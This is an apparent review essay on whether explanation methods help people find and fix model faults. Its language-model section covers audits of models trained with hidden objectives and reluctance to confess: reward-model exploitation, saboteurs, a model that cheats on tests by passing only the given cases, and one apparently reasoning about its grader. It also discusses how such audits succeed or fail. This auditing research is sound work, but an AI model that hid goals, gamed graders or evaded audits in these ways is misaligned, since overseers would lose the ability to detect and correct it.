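*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by the team that planted hospital tags in X-rays, distinguishes three places where a bug can enter. A bug can be in the training data, such as a shortcut or wrong labels, or in the model, such as a programming error that resets some of its weights. It can also arise at test time, when someone gives the network a kind of input it was not trained on.

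Fifty-four people, recruited through a university mailing list, played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs with each network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated the network's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. They firmly rejected the networks with random labels and reset weights, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The usual summary is therefore that people rely on predictions and ignore heatmaps.

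That was a sensible thing to do when the predictions were visibly wrong. The shortcut is the more informative case. Every breed had its own background in training, such as snow or a bamboo forest, and a network tested on the same backgrounds should mostly get the breed right. These are the mean ratings:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
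| Network with the shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With two of the three methods, people rated the faulty network well below the normal one, and most said that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty network slightly higher. People did reject the shortcut less convincingly than the other bugs, as Adebayo and colleagues stress, but the ratings for the first two methods are fairly encouraging. The study had no group without heatmaps, so some of the drop may have come from the odd backgrounds in the photographs. The later study with 200 participants found a smaller effect, perhaps because its shortcuts affected a single class, while the shortcuts in this study affected all ten.

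Heatmaps could not have helped people find every bug. When the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the images in a set of birds and dogs, heatmaps of the mislabelled images looked much the same as those from a network trained with the right labels. A method that ranks training images by how much each one influences its own prediction did better. A person following this ranking would have to check 11% of the set on average to reach a mislabelled image.

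### Practitioners looking for bugs

Finding out what is wrong with a network is harder than rating it. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners an hour with a faulty classifier of ten bird species. The practitioners used an interface that combined heatmaps, written lists of the features the network used, and facts about birds. The network's faults included recognising Gila woodpeckers by the cactus in the picture and having learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true only of the males.

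About two-thirds of the participants found bugs. On average they identified 3.5 bugs with suitable repairs, and at least one experienced participant found seven. Many of the proposed repairs were specific, such as treating male and female grosbeaks as separate classes.

The average should be read with caution because the researchers let people explore freely but then discussed four particular failures with them, left three experienced participants with low scores out of the plots, and had no comparison group without explanations. The most relevant finding for shortcuts is that people started from the errors in the table of predictions and did not consider that the network might be right for a bad reason unless the researchers nudged them or they came across it by chance. Some saw the heatmaps of correctly classified birds and assumed that whatever the heatmaps highlighted must be a proper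 feature.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found similar habits among data scientists working with tabular data. The models in the study were not deep networks, but one of the two explanation tools was SHAP, which people also use on deep networks. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income, an explanation tool, and questions designed to bring out six problems. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

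Two of the six tested general judgement, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and most people answered those well. The other four were faults planted in the data. By my count from the published figures, people noticed these 11 times out of 44 (25%).

One planted fault was a form of leakage. For a tenth of the people with high incomes, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average. This produced a spike at 38 in the charts, which seven of the 11 participants did not question. One of them said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

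Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. People who saw the nonsensical charts had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to the content. But they were about as willing to deploy it as the others were, and few in either group voiced suspicion. Overall, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable rating for deployment, and many justified this with the performance figures or their own intuition.

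### Clinicians and a biased model

The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 clinicians took part. Each judged two cases unaided, three with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The trial randomly assigned clinicians to receive the predictions with or without heatmaps.

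Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Healthcare Dive reports that the sound model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The heatmaps therefore made a similarly small difference with both models, although they should have increased people's trust in the sound model and reduced it in the biased one.

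The heatmaps made the models' bias easy to see. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. However, the clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to judge whether the model was faulty, and some may have noticed an odd heatmap without knowing what to do about it. The trial is good evidence that heatmaps do not protect busy users from a biased model, but weaker evidence about whether they help an engineer whose job is to find the bias.

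Other medical studies find little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, but the last gain was not significant. The same review describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than heatmaps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and trust and satisfaction reflect how much people like an explanation, so the experiment does not show that counterfactuals would expose more faults.

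### Why the results differ

The right kind of experience helps people find faults. Practitioners who had built more vision models generally found more bugs in the bird classifier, and people new to the field often did not know where to start. But the three experienced participants with low scores did not want to examine features. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept nonsensical charts. Clinicians know that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but they may be unaware that networks commonly learn such cues.

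Suspicion probably matters at least as much, as it did for people with concept scores in the blinded 2022 study. Participants in the bird study found hidden problems after a nudge. The wolf task may have worked so well partly because people who have to predict a network's output search for its rule, while people who have to approve the network are more likely to just glance at whether the heatmap looks reasonable.

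Different faults need different kinds of explanation. A heatmap is enough to reveal a fault involving the background, but not one involving a difference between two foxes' ears. Kaur and colleagues also found that people read charts of a simple additive model more accurately than SHAP charts, and with less mental effort.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much better people could do at a task if they made ideal use of an explanation and everything else they know. For judging whether a review is positive or negative, it found that most of the explanations gave people almost no new information. For example, a person reading the review can recognize "terrible" as negative without having it highlighted. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they are missing.

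People's decisions can also change for reasons other than how well they understood the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that most experiments with deliberately wrong explanations measure the joint accuracy of person and model. If that accuracy falls, the person may have understood the model less well, or may have trusted it more or less than before.

### What short tasks leave untested

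Colin and colleagues paid people $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. The HIVE studies took about seven to fourteen minutes, and the practitioners in the bird study had an hour. Real debugging can take weeks, and the engineer has usually built the model, knows where the data came from and is responsible for the result. That involvement could make engineers more careful, or more reluctant to find anything wrong.

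Participants also had few ways to test a suspicion. In most of these experiments they could only look at what the researchers had prepared, whereas an engineer who sees a highlighted corner can cover it and run the network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. Even a vague suspicion would be much more useful to someone who could test it.

In the practitioner studies, every participant had explanations and every model had faults. The studies therefore cannot separate the benefit of explanations from that of an hour's careful attention, or show how often practitioners would raise a false alarm about a sound model. A better experiment would give engineers a mix of sound and faulty networks, the training data and the freedom to run tests. A random half of the engineers would also get explanations. The researchers would then count the faults found, the false alarms and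 the hours spent.

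## Whether interpretability tools help audit language models

An audit of a language model is a search for unwanted behaviour that nobody has specified in advance. To measure how well audits work, researchers use extra training to plant a behaviour in a model, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. All the investigators can question the model and test their suspicions, and some also get interpretability tools, which read or change the model's activations. As with planted shortcuts in image networks, the researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often investigators find it with and without the tools. In most of these experiments the investigator is itself a language model, because a person who has learned the answer can't take the test again.

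### What the tools do

A sparse autoencoder gives an investigator a list of the latents most active on a piece of text, with a name for each. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next word. The result is a list of words that may hint at what the model is computing. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model writes a reply. For example, an investigator might add the difference in activations between honest and dishonest answers to try to make the reply more honest.

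An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without being asked a question. One model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions are easy to read but often wrong in their details. For example, a description of an activation from a text about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text.

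### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind. Four teams of human researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks often used to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. This gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and avoiding advice to see a doctor. To win, a team had to identify the objective that explained these habits.

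Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. One way to find it was to inspect the active latents of a sparse autoencoder, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

Later work showed that this apparent success for interpretability owed much to the training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, play the game. It won 13% of the time, and 42% when they ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own documents, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional paper. Fraser-Taliente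 and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have been a complicated way of searching the data. An auditor who has the data can search it directly, and some faults may not come from any particular document.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with tools trained only on generic text and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connects these habits.

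This is a real gain, though knowing the answer helped the researchers achieve it. They applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. When they trained it on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers, and each one needs its own expensive training run. The new win rates also cannot be compared with the earlier 13%, because the investigator, its tools and the grading rules all changed.

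### AuditBench

Testing on one target model gives little evidence about which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is growing indignation about the dignity of inanimate objects. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from demonstrations of it. The researchers also made all the models reluctant to confess, some more than others.

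The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while questioning the target, and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each choice of tools, or 896 runs per choice. These are some of the results:

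| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The target continues unfinished texts that a helper model writes | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The target continues replies that a helper model has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

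The three best tools only change how the investigator prompts the target. Text continuation did best, succeeding in 58.0% of runs overall, largely because it suits models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the less reluctant of those models and 82.6% on the more reluctant ones, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations.

The five interpretability tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect also depended on the target:

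| Source of the behaviour | Reluctance to confess | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Lower | Almost none |
| Documents | Higher | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Higher | 3.8 points worse |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. But the average includes steering towards honesty, which hurt performance a lot. The other four tools average about three points higher than chat alone. Activation oracles and steering based on confessions were the strongest, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little in any group.

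Tools with little average benefit can still help a lot with a particular behaviour. One model was sceptical of regulation whenever a user asked about specific AI laws. Among the less reluctant models trained on documents, chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for sparse autoencoders and 14 for activation oracles. Two of the prompting tools each exposed it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No interpretability tool helped expose this, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed that clue.

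The scoring is generous, since a real auditor who reported ten faults and was right about one would soon lose credibility. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how often a tool would lead an investigator to report a fault in a model that has none.

### Why useful evidence did not lead to the answer

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not make the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

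Investigators often failed to use the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model made such a difference because it generated many varied prompts that the investigator didn't have to think of itself.

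Some tools also drew the investigator away from methods that were working. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of test conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the target. In runs where the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Investigators with the summaries detected the target's tendency to give in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but detected its strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

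The hardest step was getting from evidence to the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue and easy to connect to the cheating in hindsight, but investigators asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues had the same trouble when they saw a spike at age 38 and accepted it.

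Audits can lose evidence even when they use no interpretability tools. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor who reviewed an auditing agent's output classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost those flags when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. The test was easy because the saboteurs didn't try to hide, but it suggests that agents miss sabotage partly because of how they handle large amounts of evidence.

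Giving investigators more access can worsen their results. In the repeated auditing game, investigators who could search all of the target's training data did worse than those who could search only the data from its first stage. They expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly searched there, but the fictional paper was in the first-stage data.

### How the planting affects the tools

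AuditBench did not control for how strongly each model showed its behaviour, and stronger behaviours may be easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this variation in strength in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour, by analogy with laboratory mice. They trained 61 small models, each with about a billion weights, to believe false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food, or mention submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points.

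The tools' success still varied widely. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when Szablewski and colleagues had worked the behaviour into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. The figure was 16.3% for another set of models, which had learned the behaviour from a different model's answers. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easy or hard, because the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the spread, although the researchers checked this for only one behaviour.

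Tests on planted behaviours can overstate how well the tools work. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject. The average difference in activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the subject. For example, a model trained on false baking facts produced words about cooking when they added this difference to its activations. An agent based on GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had these results and could ask five questions, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but had only chat access.

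Training on a narrow subject probably leaves this trace because every example shares the same theme, so the model can reduce its loss by encoding that theme all the time. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. A tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting a side effect of how the test models were trained. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the trace in Minder and colleagues' models, but Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect on detection. In their eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour harder to detect in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

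Auditors have a large advantage when they can compare a model with an earlier version. The tools in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally did better with this comparison, but an auditor of a newly released model may have no earlier version that lacks the fault.

Planting a behaviour can also make the tools look worse than they are, because the training may damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). However, the 19 models cover three behaviours, which could differ both in how much knowledge the models kept and in how well the lens worked. Better evidence comes from 80 models with hidden decision rules, which Wang and colleagues retrained by a gentler method without changing the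 rules. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

This relation doesn't always hold. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in 163 medical models. For race, a relative of the logit lens recovered more about the bias from models with better medical knowledge. For sex, it recovered less from models with better chat ability. So researchers can't assume that a poor result on a planted behaviour comes from damage to the model, or that a good one shows the tool works. A tool that works across many behaviours and many ways of planting them deserves more confidence than one that scores well on a single set.

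### Stronger investigators

A more capable investigator might close the tool-to-agent gap by using the tools better. It might also need them less, because it can learn more by reading and asking questions. Later results support the second possibility more, but no published study has rerun AuditBench with only the investigator changed.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and behaviours that nobody had planted. A program searches a model's ordinary answers for something unexpected, such as a coding mistake. It then edits the prompt to find the cause, measuring how often the behaviour occurs over 30 answers before and after each edit. In one case, a model seemed to have made an error because a function's parameters had misleading names.

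Opus 4.8 then predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this result held for two target models and three families of investigator. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours.

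The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation. The investigator needed to know whether one caused the other, and the tools almost never addressed that. This is a demanding test of an explanation, but it is close to what debugging requires, since an engineer wants to know what to change. The test may still understate the tools' value, because most of the behaviours were simple and anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly. The tools might be more useful for questions that such edits can't settle, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

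Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that the advantage of reading descriptions of a model's activations over reading the original text can depend on which model does the reading. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model could not report when asked. But Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the descriptions have less to add when Opus 4.8 is the reader.

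Bazzani and Mossing also found that a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful description. Every test they tracked improved in the first 100 steps of training. Over the next 400 steps, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems. Training rewards any information that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not it is useful to an auditor.

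Other recent tests are more favourable, but they use planted behaviours. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on models that narrow training had made misaligned, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both did much better than chat alone, and Minder and colleagues' simpler method did even better on average. In the medical models, all three interpretability tools helped an auditing agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find.

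Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the autoencoders revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to reason about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most such case studies don't record what an investigator could have concluded from the conversation alone, so it is usually unclear how much the tool added. They recommend treating a causal claim based on these tools as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the activations and measured the effect.

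## Whether corrections based on explanations improve image networks

To test whether explanations help repair a network as well as diagnose it, researchers correct the network and then measure it again on images where the shortcut fails. They have done this mostly with image classifiers, for which such images are fairly easy to collect or make.

### How an explanation becomes a correction

One approach is to penalise attributions where there should be none. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark the irrelevant parts of training images and then train the network with this loss:

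$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The term grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the network's probabilities. The third term discourages large weights.

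Ross and colleagues tested such corrections on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to normal.

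Marking images takes work, so Ross and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require it. They trained one network, then trained a second with a penalty on the pixels where the first network's gradients were largest, so that it had to learn a different rule. The second network already reached normal accuracy on the digits. With a real dataset, an expert would have to compare several such networks and choose the one whose predictions are based on the best reasons.

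A mask only works for a shortcut that has a location. The two methods called P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use a concept vector instead. As Delzer and Bender describe them, both fit this vector, $v$, to images of one class, some with the shortcut and some without. P-ClArC then replaces every activation $a$ with

$$h(a) = (I - vv^{\top})\,a + vv^{\top} z$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of the images without the shortcut. The first part removes whatever $a$ has along $v$, and the second part puts in the same amount for every image. If $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and $z$ is $(1, 3)$, for example, the activation $(5, 2)$ becomes $(1, 2)$. Later layers can't use a quantity that never varies. But if the proper cue lies partly along $v$, the projection removes some of that too.

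RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with an extra penalty:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \big(\nabla_a\,[\,m \cdot f(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(a)$ is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from $a$, and $m$ weights the classes. The expression inside the brackets is the sensitivity on which concept scores are based, so the penalty trains the network not to respond to a small step along $v$.

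Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. A generator makes a counterfactual explanation for each image, and a teacher judges whether the altered image now belongs to the other class. If the generator has only made the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder, the teacher judges that the face is still unsmiling, and CFKD adds the image to the training data with the label "unsmiling", which gives the rare group another example. If the generator changed the mouth instead, CFKD discards the image. Finally, it retrains the network on the enlarged dataset.

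CFKD generates its own counterexamples to the shortcut, so it can work when the data contain none. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and the other methods here don't apply in that case. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that CFKD still helped on two datasets with a perfect correlation.

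### Corrections that use no explanation

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the whole network except its last layer, and retrains that layer on a set with equally many images from every combination of class and shortcut. It assumes that the network has already learned the proper cue and merely gives it too little weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains all the layers to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

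$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[L(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

In practice it gives each group a weight and raises the weight of groups with a high loss.

Both methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, so someone must have found it already. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need the same labels. CFKD doesn't, but it needs a teacher who can recognise the true class. A comparison of these methods therefore also compares the kinds of help each receives.

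### A trial on nine versions of five datasets

Delzer and Bender (April 2026) ran all five methods on the same faulty networks. They used five datasets, including the dark and bright squares and the smiling faces with watermarks. In the third, networks classify people as blond or not, and the shortcut is sex. In the fourth, Camelyon17, they detect cancer in breast tissue, and the shortcut is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals. The fifth has microscope images of ovarian follicles. The proper sign of a growing follicle is extra layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger, so size is a naturally occurring shortcut.

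The first four datasets each have two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut holds for 98% of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appears in half the images of one class and almost none of the other, so only one group is rare. Each rare group has 10 images, eight for training and two for validation. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images and only one version.

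These are the average group accuracies on test images. DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC had the true group labels. The last two rows are averages over the nine versions.

| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
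| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
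| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD came first in six versions and second in two. In average group accuracy, the three methods based on explanations also beat the other two on average. But in worst-group accuracy, P-ClArC and Group DRO were level, and CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC shrank to about three points.

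Even the best method, CFKD, left large faults. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, the corrected network still misclassified more than half the images in its worst group. On the asymmetric version, CFKD brought no gain on average and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not tell from the altered tissue images what had gone wrong, because judging them takes a pathologist's training. This is a real weakness in CFKD, which is meant to give explanations that a person can check.

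DFR failed on the squares because it had only 32 images for retraining, eight from each group, all taken from the network's own training data. The network already classified these images perfectly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network classified 81.6% correctly, and it came within about a point of CFKD. DFR's inventors recommend using images that the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender did not do this because it would have required giving DFR extra data or training every network on less, and they acknowledge that their choice probably made DFR less effective.

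### Group labels from SpRAy

In practice, engineers don't have a list of which images contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender repeated the trial with labels from SpRAy, which groups images with similar heatmaps. This version of the trial comes closest to testing the whole process, from finding a shortcut to correcting it.

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The labels for the squares were almost perfect. For the symmetric version of the smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. It gave no usable labels for either version of blond hair.

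These results also depended heavily on human help. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers plotted each heatmap as a point and drew the clusters by hand. They tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. An engineer without that knowledge would probably have done worse.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed other shortcuts. On Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar that appeared in only one class, and on the blond dataset it often grouped people by background colour. The researchers could not check whether these features were shortcuts because nobody had labelled the images for them.

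In the five versions where SpRAy's labels were usable, replacing the true labels with them lowered the scores of the four methods that need labels only moderately, by about one to four points on average. Individual results varied much more. For example, RR-ClArC fell to 68.8% on the follicles, below the uncorrected network.

### How far the trial favours CFKD

CFKD's teacher was another network, an "oracle" that Delzer and Bender trained on data without the shortcut. This makes the experiment repeatable, but anyone who had such data could train the final network on it directly. The oracle stands in for a human expert. The method generates four altered images per original, so the expert would have to judge about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000.

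The network may also have learned things from the oracle that are unrelated to the shortcut. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved networks even when the training data contained no planted correlation. They suggest that it corrected other, unknown shortcuts, but the networks may instead have improved because they learned from a better-trained one.

There is less evidence from human teachers. Bender and colleagues had a person teach the network on the squares, with a weaker shortcut. The network improved, though less than with the oracle, and telling a dark square from a bright one takes no expertise. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a trial with a human teacher on the follicles, in three rounds of 100 altered images. Afterwards the generator changed the cells instead of the follicle's size, which is encouraging, but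 the researchers had no data without the shortcut, so they could not measure accuracy.

The validation images are a bigger problem for the other methods. With two images in each rare group, classifying one more of them correctly raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings, and the researchers chose among them using this very noisy score. On the follicles, they picked a P-ClArC network that scored 76.6% on the test images. Changing only how it computed the concept vector would have raised this to 81.1%.

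Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. On the symmetric squares, SpRAy's labels were wrong for only about three images in 1,000, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. The researchers also corrected just one network per version, all of the same design. A lead of two or three points in a single row is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, but CFKD's 15-point lead on the symmetric squares is unlikely to be due to chance.

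Sidney Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so the study is not an independent test of it. The five CFKD scores in the 2025 paper are identical to those for the same datasets in the 2026 paper, which suggests that both papers report the same runs. But DFR's scores changed between the two papers, from 73.3% to 82.7% on the follicles and from 71.9% to 63.2% on the symmetric Camelyon17. The size of CFKD's lead over DFR evidently depends on details of how the researchers ran DFR.

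The advantage also shrinks for networks that start from better features. Bender and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images, and retrained only a final layer on top of it. The uncorrected version scored 70.6%, DFR 73.6% and CFKD 75.2%. Many engineers now start from a network like this, so they may more realistically expect a gain of a few points than one of 43 points.

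### Whether the content of the explanation matters

A correction can improve a network for reasons unrelated to the explanation it is based on. Any extra penalty or data changes training, and that alone may make the network rely less on a shortcut. Repeating the correction with a deliberately wrong explanation can test for this.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested corrections based on explanations in networks that answer questions about pictures. These networks often ignore the picture and give the most common answer to that type of question. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to prevent this by training the network to be most sensitive to the regions that people consider relevant. The researchers trained networks with each method using the relevant regions, the opposite regions or random ones. They evaluated the networks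 on a shifted test, where the common answers differ from those in the training data, and an ordinary test, where they are the same.

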